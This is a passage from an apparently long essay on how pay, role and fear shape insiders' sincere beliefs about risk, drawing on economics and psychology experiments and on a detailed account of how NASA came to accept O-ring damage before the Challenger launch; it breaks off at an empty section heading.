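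Viscusi and O'Connor's 1984 experiment tested whether chemical workers' beliefs about the danger of their jobs respond to information. *Individual Updating of Subjective Probability of Homicide Victimization* (2023) summarizes the method and uses the experiment as the starting point for its model. The 335 participants worked for three large American chemical companies. Each marked the danger of their job on a line from very safe to dangerous. The line also showed the average US private-sector rate of accidents and disease for comparison. The researchers converted the marks into probabilities. They then showed each worker a hazard label for a chemical that would supposedly replace the one they used, and asked the questions again.

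Workers who read a label for sodium bicarbonate (baking soda) lowered their estimates of the job's risk. Those who read about asbestos or TNT raised their estimates and wanted more pay, and some would no longer have taken the job. These sensible reactions count against the idea that people in hazardous work ignore warnings.

They are a weaker test of Akerlof and Dickens's theory, though. The label described a substance that the workers had not yet handled, so they had no comfortable belief about it to protect. A closer test would have told them that a chemical they had been breathing for years was dangerous.

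For *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (2024), Orhun, Cohn and Raymond surveyed American workers in May 2020 whom the pandemic had sent home and whose employers had set a date for their return. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Compared with people due back later, those due back soon thought that going to work would add less to their risk of infection and that their risk if they stayed at home was higher. Beliefs varied more with the return date among people who had more at stake.

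Self-selection is a poor explanation because employers chose the return dates. Employers may have reopened the safest workplaces first, or people due back soon may have heard more about masks and ventilation, but neither would explain why those due back soon were gloomier about their own homes. Still, the researchers compared different people at one time and did not follow each person as the date approached.

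Not all workers respond to danger by playing it down. For her book *The Nuclear Peninsula*, the anthropologist Françoise Zonabend studied the nuclear reprocessing plant at La Hague, in Normandy. Workers there distinguished "kamikazes," who faced radiation with bravado, from "rentiers," who rationed their permitted doses as carefully as people living off savings ration money. Rentiers had to keep the danger in mind to limit their exposure. The kamikazes' bravado could have come from a low estimate of the risk, a high tolerance for it, or a wish to impress their coworkers. Interviews can suggest which, but they can't show what a kamikaze believed before he worked at the plant.

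### The psychology underneath

Akerlof and Dickens took their central idea from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to FEE's summary, a person who regrets or doubts a decision can relieve the discomfort by reversing the decision, thinking better of the chosen option, thinking worse of the rejected one, or deciding that the two were much alike. People can also avoid unwelcome information or disparage whoever brings it.

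Only some ways of reducing dissonance would lower a worried engineer's estimate of the risk. She could quit, dwell on the good her company does, or tell herself that every job has its dangers. Believing that a careless rival would take her employer's place also makes staying more comfortable, without changing her estimate of the total risk. High risk estimates from an AI company's staff therefore don't prove that they feel no dissonance.

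Most laboratory studies of dissonance have asked students to write an essay in favor of something they oppose, a much milder task than working with TNT. Under the usual version of the theory, a student who felt free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what she wrote, so she feels more dissonance and moves her opinion further toward the essay. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a very large effect of this kind, 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten students in each group.

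Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most laboratories, the experimenters had two groups of students list arguments for raising their own tuition fees. They simply told one group to begin, and reminded the other that the choice was completely theirs. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies that a university committee might examine.

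Choice made no detectable difference to students' opinions. On a nine-point scale, support for the unpopular policy rose by 1.00 points among students who were free to refuse to write the essay and by 0.97 among those who were told to write it. It rose by 0.47 in the third group, who had not argued for the policy. The estimated effect of choice on opinions after the essay was −0.03 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with effects from −0.10 to 0.04.

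Critics replied that the students told to write may have felt fairly free, since they rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9. If so, the experiment compared some choice with more choice. The replication team answered in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that several earlier experiments had reported the expected effect even though their low-choice groups felt even freer. Most of those experiments had about 10 to 25 people per group, compared with an average of 1,274 in the replication.

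The team doesn't think it has disproved the theory, and it tested only one of several methods for studying dissonance. But it warns against rescuing the theory too easily. If a student can relieve dissonance by changing her opinion, deciding that the issue is trivial, or blaming her discomfort on something else, researchers can make almost any result fit the theory.

Arguing for the policy by choice made students more favorable to it than the third group, by 0.26 standard deviations. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one who had argued for the policy would be more favorable about 57% of the time. Most students were still firmly against higher fees.

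The cause of this small shift is less clear. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the third group, as Festinger would expect. But among those who had freely argued for the policy, the most uncomfortable favored it least afterward, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort caused the shift. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

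Engineers assigned to a hazardous project may not judge its risk more coolly than those who volunteered, even though they have no decision of their own to justify. The replication gives little support for expecting such a difference, and the workers who grew optimistic about returning during the pandemic had no choice either.

The failed replication weakens Akerlof and Dickens's model less than the paper's title suggests. The workers in the model want to escape fear, a motive people can have whether or not they made a free choice, and the pandemic study bears on that motive more directly than the replication's essays about tuition do. Neither study shows how much years in a hazardous job would change someone's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

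### Signs that the job has changed someone's beliefs

Unused protective equipment, the most obvious sign of what the model describes, has other explanations. *Listening to the Workforce* (2026), which reviews research on construction workers, describes a study by Loosemore and Malouf of attitudes before and after safety training. After the training, the workers better understood that safety mattered, but they still found the measures burdensome. Someone who doesn't wear a harness on a roof may know exactly how dangerous the roof is and leave the harness off because it is a burden.

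The worker may also have stopped minding the danger. Yang (2025) restates Akerlof and Dickens's idea as gradual desensitization, in which people in high-risk industries come to care less about safety rules. To distinguish this change in risk tolerance from a change in belief, a surveyor has to ask workers how likely they think an accident is, as well as observe whether they wear safety equipment.

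When workers don't wear safety equipment, an unexpected improvement in it can help show whether they found it too burdensome or were denying the risk. If a lighter harness arrives and everyone starts using it, the old one was probably just uncomfortable. In the model, workers who decided long ago that the risk was zero would see no reason to wear the new harness either, but newcomers, who haven't settled on a belief yet, would take the lower burden into account. If only the recent recruits wear it, that is therefore a worrying sign of denial among the veterans, though they can have stubborn habits for other reasons.

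Stronger evidence comes from beliefs that change after people commit to a job, without new information. A surveyor could ask candidates for the probability of a defined disaster when they receive an offer and again just before their first day. If those who accept lower their estimate from 10% to 6%, the commitment itself may have changed their belief. The surveyor must compare the same people's answers to rule out self-selection, and should also ask what they have read or heard in between, since a recruiter may have given them real evidence about the risk.

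Once people start work they learn things every day, so a fall in their estimate of the risk is harder to interpret. Their response to bad news can be more revealing than the estimate. Kovach (2015) models a person who distorts new information to make their past actions look wise. A company could give its engineers two findings of equal strength, one that should triple their estimate of the odds of a disaster and one that should cut it to a third. Each should shift their log-odds by 1.1, in opposite directions. If the engineers lower theirs by the full 1.1 for the good news but raise them by only 0.3 for the bad, they need to explain what was wrong with the finding that pointed to more danger.

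Reassignments can also help show whether a job changes workers' beliefs about risk. In the model of *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, beliefs depend on the action a person takes, so someone required to act differently might believe differently too. When a company closes a project for budget reasons and moves its engineers elsewhere, it can survey them before and after the move about how dangerous the project was. If their estimates jump within a few weeks, though nobody has learned anything new about the technology, the job was probably keeping them low. Both surveys would have to be anonymous, or the engineers might just feel freer after the move to say what they had thought all along.

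## How pay and role shape what people believe

The novelist Upton Sinclair wrote in the 1930s that "it is difficult to get a man to understand something" when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This is hard to check for any particular person. An engineer who is well paid to work on a reactor and calls it safe may have believed that before she took the job, or she may know it is unsafe and be hiding it.

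To show that Sinclair was right, an experimenter has to assign the role or the payment at random, so that both groups start with the same views on average, and then find that their sincere beliefs differ. Standard economics gives little reason to expect a difference because, as Molnar and Loewenstein explain in *Thoughts and Players*, it treats beliefs only as inputs to decisions. People should therefore want accurate beliefs and err equally often in either direction. Molnar and Loewenstein prefer an older view, which they trace to Jeremy Bentham, that beliefs also bring pleasure and pain directly. On this view, someone who likes to think of herself as competent and decent has a reason to believe her work is safe, whatever it pays.

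### Plaintiffs and defendants

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, used the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material. They then negotiated in pairs, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant, and paid legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement.

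Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after making their predictions. The economist David Autor explains in his lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), that people who learn their side late should disagree less, because it's easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

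People who learned their side later disagreed less and settled more often. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, report that this timing narrowed the gap between the two sides' predictions by 0.93 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.39 in a replication by Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Hippel and Hoeppner also found fewer settlements among people who knew their side first, but the effect was so much smaller than the original that one of their statistical tests favored no effect. They attributed the whole drop in settlements to people giving extra weight to the legal arguments that helped their own side.

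Participants in the original experiment earned a $1 bonus if their prediction was within $5,000 of the judge's award, the same amount they could gain by moving the settlement $10,000 in their favor. The bias persisted despite the bonus, but everyone was offered the same amount, so the experiment can't show whether a larger bonus would have reduced the bias.

In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) found in *Creating Convergence* that asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case first worked better. They recruited 98 business students and again rewarded accurate predictions, this time with money or points toward a grade. Without this step, plaintiffs predicted awards $21,783 higher than defendants did, on average. With it, the gap was only $4,676, which could easily be chance, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from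 35% to 4%.

In the researchers' earlier work, warning people about the bias had not helped. People who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An executive who tells a board she is aware of her conflict of interest therefore gives it little reason to trust her estimate more.

### Debaters who draw a side

Business students may be easier to sway than people who argue for a living. Schwardmann and colleagues tested 473 experienced debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organizers randomly decide who argues for and against each motion. One motion was that the European Union should not have introduced freedom of movement. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would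 help one side.

The debaters gave the convenient answer about 7 percentage points more probability than their opponents did. When asked how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the parallel debates, in which they weren't speaking, the two sides differed by about 6 points. But when they divided money between charities, one of which favored a side of the motion, the assigned side made no clear difference until after the debate.

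Around the middle of the scale, a 7-point gap is about 0.3 in log-odds. Adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions but had no side to defend, gave answers midway between the two groups, so being assigned a side moved a typical debater about 0.15 from a neutral view. That shift is far smaller than the gap of 6.9 between NASA's engineers and managers, though the debaters' role had only 15 minutes to influence them, rather than a career.

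Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't reliably bring the two sides' beliefs closer together. The gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points after the debate, and four-fifths of that remained the next day. The gap was 4 points among debaters with more years of practice and 10 points among the rest, but experienced and less experienced debaters were equally biased about which side would win elsewhere. The bias persists in a community that knows about it, since the adjudicators expected debaters to persuade themselves and even overestimated how much the debaters' factual beliefs would shift.

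At two of the competitions, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50 to see whether more money would narrow the gaps. With the larger prize, the gap in factual beliefs stayed at about 8 points. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this drop could have been due to chance.

The tenfold increase is a weaker test than it sounds, because small errors cost very little under the scoring rule. Distorting a belief lowers the expected chance of winning the prize by the square of the distortion. A debater who shaded a belief by 7 points would lose 0.07², or about half a percentage point, which is worth about 25 cents when the prize is €50. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a higher cost of about €2 by comparing debaters' chances of winning with adjudicators', but the adjudicators may also have known more. Both sums are small for someone trying to win a tournament.

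Debaters seem to have persuaded themselves partly by thinking up more arguments for their own side and then not correcting for that imbalance. An engineer who spends six months writing the case that a system is safe is in a similar position, unlike a colleague on the same salary who spends those months trying to break it. A board should therefore ask what each person's job requires them to argue, as well as what it pays.

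Debaters also scored higher when their beliefs matched the side they had drawn. If this holds outside debating, a company will do best by sending the people who most sincerely believe its product is safe to talk to regulators, so regulators shouldn't treat that sincerity as evidence of safety.

These experiments assigned people a role, while Sinclair was talking about pay. Schwardmann and colleagues' review of earlier research includes a test closer to his claim, by Chen and Gesche (2017), in which 99 participants advised others on an investment. Advisers who could earn a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. If they had only been misleading their clients, they would have had no reason to choose it too.

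### Threats that change what people see

People may also misjudge evidence because the truth would frighten them, even when they have nobody to persuade. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed people patterns and paid them to identify each one correctly. In the first experiment, 60 participants in Amsterdam said whether a briefly flashed pattern tilted left or right. When it tilted one way, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers had no effect on the shock, so they had no incentive to misreport what they saw.

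Participants were about 4 percentage points less accurate when the pattern was linked to a shock. Three online experiments used a loss of money instead of a shock and found the same bias. Across all four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones.

Ambiguity made the bias worse. In the shock experiment, the bias was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2 to 3 points for the others. Evidence about rare disasters is usually ambiguous, so the bias may affect insiders' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe more than their estimates of how often a pump fails.

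In the first three experiments, the largest prize for accuracy was up to 200 times the smallest, but larger prizes didn't reduce the bias. Participants noticed the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they couldn't look at the pattern again after it disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could improve their evidence by counting. They had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Those who said they sometimes counted the dots were less biased when the prize was larger, and those who always counted showed little bias. Because participants chose whether to count, those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the results suggest that paying engineers for accurate forecasts will do little unless they can run tests that would settle the question.

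Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment compared losing money with failing to gain it. The possible payments were the same, but one group started with £16 and could lose 50p at a time, while the other started with nothing and could gain 50p at a time. The group facing losses leaned toward the comforting answer by about 14 points, while the other leaned about 5 points the other way, perhaps because some were hedging so that they might win the accuracy bonus if they missed a gain.

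If the same is true of pay, an employee who already counts her shares as part of her wealth may be more biased than an applicant who hopes to receive some. But a larger possible loss doesn't necessarily cause more bias. When the researchers raised the possible loss from 10p to £5 in an earlier experiment, participants became more anxious, but their bias barely changed. A board therefore can't assume that an executive with fifty times as many shares as an engineer is much more biased.

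### Did the bankers believe in the housing boom?

Outside a laboratory, it is harder to tell whether insiders believe their own reassurances. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the managers responsible knew house prices would crash and kept selling because of their bonuses.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used property records to trace how 400 mid-level managers in the securitization business bought and sold their own homes. They compared these managers with 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate and 400 stock analysts who covered other industries. Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold their houses, moved somewhere cheaper or at least avoided buying more property.

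On average, they did none of this between 2004 and 2006. Some groups of managers increased their exposure to housing more aggressively than the lawyers and analysts did, by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. Their homes were also worse investments. They seem to have misjudged the market rather than lied about it.

Large bonuses may have helped them afford those houses, and people buy homes for reasons other than profit, but someone who expects a crash has little reason to buy a second home just before it, even if she has the cash. The evidence on what caused the managers' optimism is weaker, because people who were already confident about housing may have been more likely to go into securitization. The study covers mid-level managers, so it provides little evidence about what the chief executives believed.

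A similar check is possible in other industries when insiders would suffer from the harm they discount. A regulator could find out whether a chemical plant's managers live downwind of it. This wouldn't work for a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, since insiders would have nowhere safer to move.

### When denial spreads through a group

Colleagues may correct a worker who fools herself, or the whole group may fool itself. The psychologist Irving Janis called the second outcome groupthink in 1972, after studying policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2008) built an economic model of when it happens.

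In Bénabou's model, people working on a joint project all receive the same bad news about it. Each person can face the news and stop work, or put it out of mind and carry on. As in Akerlof and Dickens's model of hazardous jobs, people care about how they feel now about what lies ahead. Bénabou adds that each person's future also depends on what the others do.

Leaving out some of his details, a worker will choose denial if

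s × (H + d × D) > K

Here H is what she would expect to gain if the project were as good as she had hoped, and d is the share of her colleagues who are in denial. D is the loss she would suffer if they all carried on, and K is the loss denial causes her personally, including wasted effort and any damage she does to herself. The weight s measures how much she cares about hope and dread while she waits.

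If she faces the news, she dreads a loss of d × D. If she denies it, she looks forward to a gain of H, so denial improves her outlook by H + d × D. The loss her colleagues cause will come whatever she believes, so it makes the truth more unpleasant without adding to the harm of denial.

Suppose H is $20,000, D is $60,000, K is $25,000 and s is 0.5. If none of her colleagues are in denial, the comfort of denial is worth 0.5 × $20,000, or $10,000, which is less than the $25,000 it costs, so she faces the news. If all of them are in denial, the comfort is worth 0.5 × $80,000, or $40,000, so she joins them. The tipping point is where half of them are in denial. Two teams with the same evidence and equally sensible people could therefore end up with opposite beliefs, depending on how many people in each team were in denial at the start.

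Now suppose she can easily sell her shares and find another job, so her colleagues can cost her at most $20,000. Even if they are all in denial, the comfort is worth only $20,000, so she still faces the news. In this model, denial spreads when other people's denial harms someone who can't easily escape the harm.

Denial limits itself when an employee benefits from her colleagues' denial. Suppose their continued work would bring her $10,000 even though the project is worse than hoped, and denial costs her $8,000. If nobody else is in denial, the comfort is worth $10,000 to her, so she will choose denial. If everyone else is in denial, the truth is less unpleasant and the comfort is worth only $5,000. Denial stops spreading when 40% of the group has adopted it, because the comfort is then worth no more than the $8,000 it costs.

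In Bénabou's model, everyone already has the same information, whereas in ordinary herding, people copy others because they think the others know something. Sharing information corrects herding, but recirculating the test results or polling more members won't help a team that has settled into denial.

The model also predicts that beliefs pass from leaders to subordinates, because a leader's mistakes harm her subordinates more than theirs harm her. In the first example, suppose the leader's denial accounts for $50,000 of the $60,000 loss. If only she is in denial, the comfort of denial is worth $35,000 to her staff, and they will join her. If she accepts the facts while everyone else is in denial, that comfort is worth only $15,000, so their denial won't last.

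Bénabou opens his paper with Feynman's passage about the shuttle, but that example doesn't fit this prediction well. NASA's working engineers put the risk about a thousand times higher than management did, so they hadn't adopted their leaders' beliefs. This may be because they saw failures and test data at first hand, whereas in the model everyone gets the same news. Leaders may have more influence on what staff believe when staff depend on them for information.

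Bénabou cites cases from NASA, Enron and the investment banks as evidence. He argues that greed alone can't explain them, since many of those involved failed to sell their own holdings and lost heavily. That is consistent with the study of securitization managers' homes. But these cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often groups in the same position faced the facts. A proper test of the model would compare groups that received the same bad news but differed in how easily their members could leave.

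An AI catastrophe would meet the model's condition even for people outside AI companies. An employee who quits can escape a collapse in her company's share price, but not a disaster that reaches everyone. Her former colleagues' denial can therefore still harm her, so under the model she still has a reason to deny the danger after she leaves. The same is true of people who have never worked in AI.

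### Small stakes and people paid to worry

The experiments show that assigned roles and threats can change sincere beliefs, but not how much a career would change them. Participants argued for an hour or two and stood to win or lose modest sums. An executive may have millions of dollars at stake and ten years to collect arguments for her side. Over those years she can also learn from experience where she is wrong about frequent failures, but she can't learn this way about a catastrophe that has never happened.

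None of the experiments covered very small probabilities either, so nobody knows whether a role shifts log-odds by the same amount at 1% as it does near 50%. If it does, a shift of 0.15 would raise a 1% risk to about 1.2%, which would hardly matter to a board.

People who profit from alarm face the same pressures. Plaintiffs in the mock lawsuit had a motive to expect a large award, and defendants had a motive to expect a small one. Debaters on both sides persuaded themselves about equally. A campaigner whose donations depend on a danger, or a consultant who sells protection against it, may overestimate the risk as sincerely as an engineer underestimates it. Averaging the two sides' estimates won't reliably remove the bias, because one side may have far more at stake.

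A company could measure the effect of role on its own staff by repeating the debating experiment. It would randomly assign engineers to argue in writing that a system is safe or that it isn't, then ask each of them privately for the probability of a defined accident. Because the assignment is random, a consistent gap between the two groups' estimates would show how far a few weeks of advocacy can move beliefs in that company. The experiment would not measure the effect of pay, which both groups share.

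### What to record beside an estimate

Anyone who collects an insider's estimate should record what the insider stands to gain or lose from the answer. The purpose here is to interpret the estimate, though disclosure may also serve as a safeguard. If the insider owns shares, the record should include roughly what fraction of her wealth they represent, when she can sell them and what would happen to their value if the project stopped. An outside critic should answer equivalent questions about grants, legal fees and investments in rival technologies.

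Career prospects can matter as much as shares. A programmer at an AI company could probably find other work if her project closed, but a specialist in one type of reactor might have to start again. The record should also show whether an insider's job requires defending the technology to customers or regulators, and whether a high estimate of risk would threaten the insider's next promotion.

Finally, the board should check whether her view predates the job by looking for a dated paper, talk or message from before the offer. Her recollection isn't enough, because memory is unreliable on such questions. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research in which managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. If she put the risk at 1% before she joined and still does, the job didn't create her low estimate, though that estimate may be why she took the job.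 If she used to say 10%, the board should ask what she has learned since then and have someone with nothing at stake check whether what she learned justifies the change.

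## How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from one of its two booster rockets because the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint, had failed. Inspectors had first found a damaged O-ring in a recovered booster in 1981. Over the next four years, NASA and the company that built the boosters studied the damage, recorded their reasons for accepting it, and kept flying the shuttle.

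Pay and role influence beliefs one person at a time. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings through official reviews, so the change can be traced from flight to flight.

### The joint and its seals

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made each booster's steel case in segments, and workers stacked them at the launch site. The segments met at "field joints," where the rim of one fit into a U-shaped groove on the next. Two O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and 12 feet across, ran around each joint, the second behind the first as a backup. A layer of putty on the inside shielded both from the burning fuel.

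The joint was designed so that hot gas would never touch the rubber O-rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, when the fuel ignited, the rising pressure was supposed to push on the putty, the putty would compress the air behind it, and the air would press the first O-ring tightly into the gap between the metal parts.

In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a case at high pressure and found that the gap in the joint opened when it should have closed. Feynman (1987) explained that the joint was three times as thick as the wall of the rocket, so under pressure the wall bulged outward and pulled the joint open. To keep the gap sealed, the O-ring had to spring back into shape within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly. The second O-ring could also lift off the metal, leaving no backup.

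Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, objected strongly. Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable," and in 1978 he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Thiokol's engineers didn't believe the opening would cause significant problems. NASA settled for larger O-rings and thicker shims, which are strips of metal that tighten the fit.

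By December 1982, more tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the second O-ring would not work as a backup once the joint opened. NASA's rules required a shuttle system to survive the failure of a part, so the joint now needed a waiver. Headquarters granted one in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, a senior manager involved in the waiver, told the Presidential Commission he had assumed there would still be a backup most of the time.

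### Five years of damage

The first damage came on the shuttle's second flight, when gas went through a hole in the putty and eroded an O-ring. For the next two years, every field joint that NASA recovered was undamaged. Then the damage became common. By the Commission's list, one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint, compared with six of the next 15. A similar joint at the rocket's nozzle, with its own pair of O-rings, had even more damage.

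| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded 0.053 inches of the first O-ring in a field joint | Officials did not discuss it at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated a maximum erosion that the seal could survive |
| January 1985 | Soot got past the first O-ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second O-ring | Headquarters accepted the risk, citing "limited exposure" and the backup |
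| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first O-ring never sealed and the second eroded | NASA blamed a weak leak test and raised its pressure |
| October 1985 | Soot got past the first O-ring in two field joints | Officials did not mention it at the next flight's top-level review |

The response to the February 1984 flight set the pattern for later decisions. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed at about three times the pressure inside a booster. NASA therefore agreed to fly "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." The margin between the two figures was only about 5%, though managers later cited a test in which an O-ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing.

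The original standard had allowed no erosion. Engineers now expected erosion and had quantified it, and when worse damage appeared in January 1985, headquarters cited the 1984 reasoning to justify the next launch.

Officials described the O-rings as having a safety factor of three, because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests. Feynman thought this misused the term. If an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. He also found that the predicted maximum erosion came from a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve.

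In April 1985 a nozzle O-ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, said the prediction applied only to an O-ring that sealed, and this one never had. He concluded that a low-pressure leak test had missed the bad seal because putty blocked the leak, so NASA raised the test pressure for nozzle joints, as it already had for field joints. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested to him that an analysis that had failed for one joint was at least suspect for the other.

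The air used in the stronger test blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the O-rings through them. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 88% at the highest. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes, but they preferred some erosion to an O-ring that might not seal.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) describes this history as a gradual descent into poor judgment. She describes a repeated sequence in which a sign of danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The April 1985 damage fits this sequence well. In July Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint," which required officials to address the problem at every review until they had resolved it. Engineers found a cause and a remedy, Mulloy waived the constraint,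 and the next shuttle launched on July 29. He also waived it for the following five flights.

NASA then treated each safe return as a reason to launch again, although 24 safe flights were likely whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

The erosion in field joints did not get steadily deeper, which may help explain the managers' confidence. The 0.053 inches from 1981 remained the deepest erosion in any field joint that NASA recovered, and Mulloy pointed out that an O-ring could lose more than twice that much and still seal. But damage had become more frequent, and gas was now getting past the first O-ring before it sealed. A limit on erosion depth gave little information about these leaks.

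Thiokol's engineers were growing alarmed. On July 31, 1985, Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice president of engineering that if the April failure happened again in a field joint, it could kill the crew. At NASA headquarters in August, program managers called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" but concluded on the same page that it was safe to continue flying. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

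In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on January 23, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy said the closure was an error.

### Culture, production and structural secrecy

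Vaughan gives three conditions that allowed the sequence to continue. The first is the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers who dealt with the boosters every day. She told Davies (1996, *Risk in the rules*) that they expected a new technology to have problems and saw their job as understanding and correcting them. They had some grounds for confidence, because Thiokol had based the joint on the Titan rocket's, and more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. But in 1984 an engineer at another contractor had warned Mulloy that the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than Titan's.

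Production pressure is the second condition. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly on cost, although its proposal ranked last of four on design, development and verification. By 1985 a better joint would have taken years to introduce, and flights continued. In Vaughan's account, schedules and budgets had become such an ordinary part of engineering that people could compromise without feeling they were trading away safety.

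Her third condition, structural secrecy, means that hierarchy and division of labor keep information scattered even if nobody hides it. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. For the review at headquarters, Marshall cut it to one page and left out temperature. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in Houston, later found that the booster project had not classified erosion as an anomaly, so his office never received the reports that this classification would have required. Headquarters also bypassed him by sending the money for new test casings directly to Marshall. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the O-ring seal "the secret seal."

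Structural secrecy and deliberate concealment can look the same to senior managers. The Presidential Commission suspected Marshall's managers of habitually keeping serious problems within Marshall instead of reporting them to their superiors. Its best evidence was that Marshall apparently had not reported the launch constraint to Aldrich's level, although NASA's procedures required it to.

### The night before the launch

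On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the overnight forecast for Florida was well below freezing. That evening they argued by teleconference that Challenger should not launch unless its O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature on the coldest previous flight. Robert Lund, the vice president whom Boisjoly had warned in July, presented the recommendation.

Boisjoly said the soot he had seen after that flight was "jet black" and spread around nearly a third of the joint. Thiokol had also tested how well an O-ring could stay in contact with moving metal. At 100°F it stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

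NASA's managers also had evidence for their view. Soot had also got past O-rings at 75°F in October. A test motor had fired at 40°F without damage, and O-rings had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F. These tests were less reassuring than they seemed, because technicians had smoothed the putty in the test motors and the laboratory device wasn't a real joint. But Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

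The full flight records would have helped him. That night the participants compared only the flights with damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Presidential Commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

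That calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the leak-test pressure in field joints. Among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. A split that extreme would happen by chance about once in 90 times, so the evidence was still a strong warning. The joint that failed was at roughly 28°F, about 25 degrees colder than any joint on an earlier flight, so even with the full record, the engineers could not have known how much worse the damage would be.

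George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that the company was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. He also said something about having to wait until April, and later explained that a 53°F limit could have delayed the launch that long.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody would listen. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

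Lund told the Presidential Commission that he had always had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying to prove that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Under this burden of proof, not knowing how the O-rings would behave in the cold counted in favor of launching.

Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project for Thiokol, was with the NASA managers in Florida and kept arguing for a delay. He told them he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy called Aldrich about bad weather in the area where ships would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. None of the four top launch officials knew that Thiokol had objected.

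### Where Feynman's numbers came from

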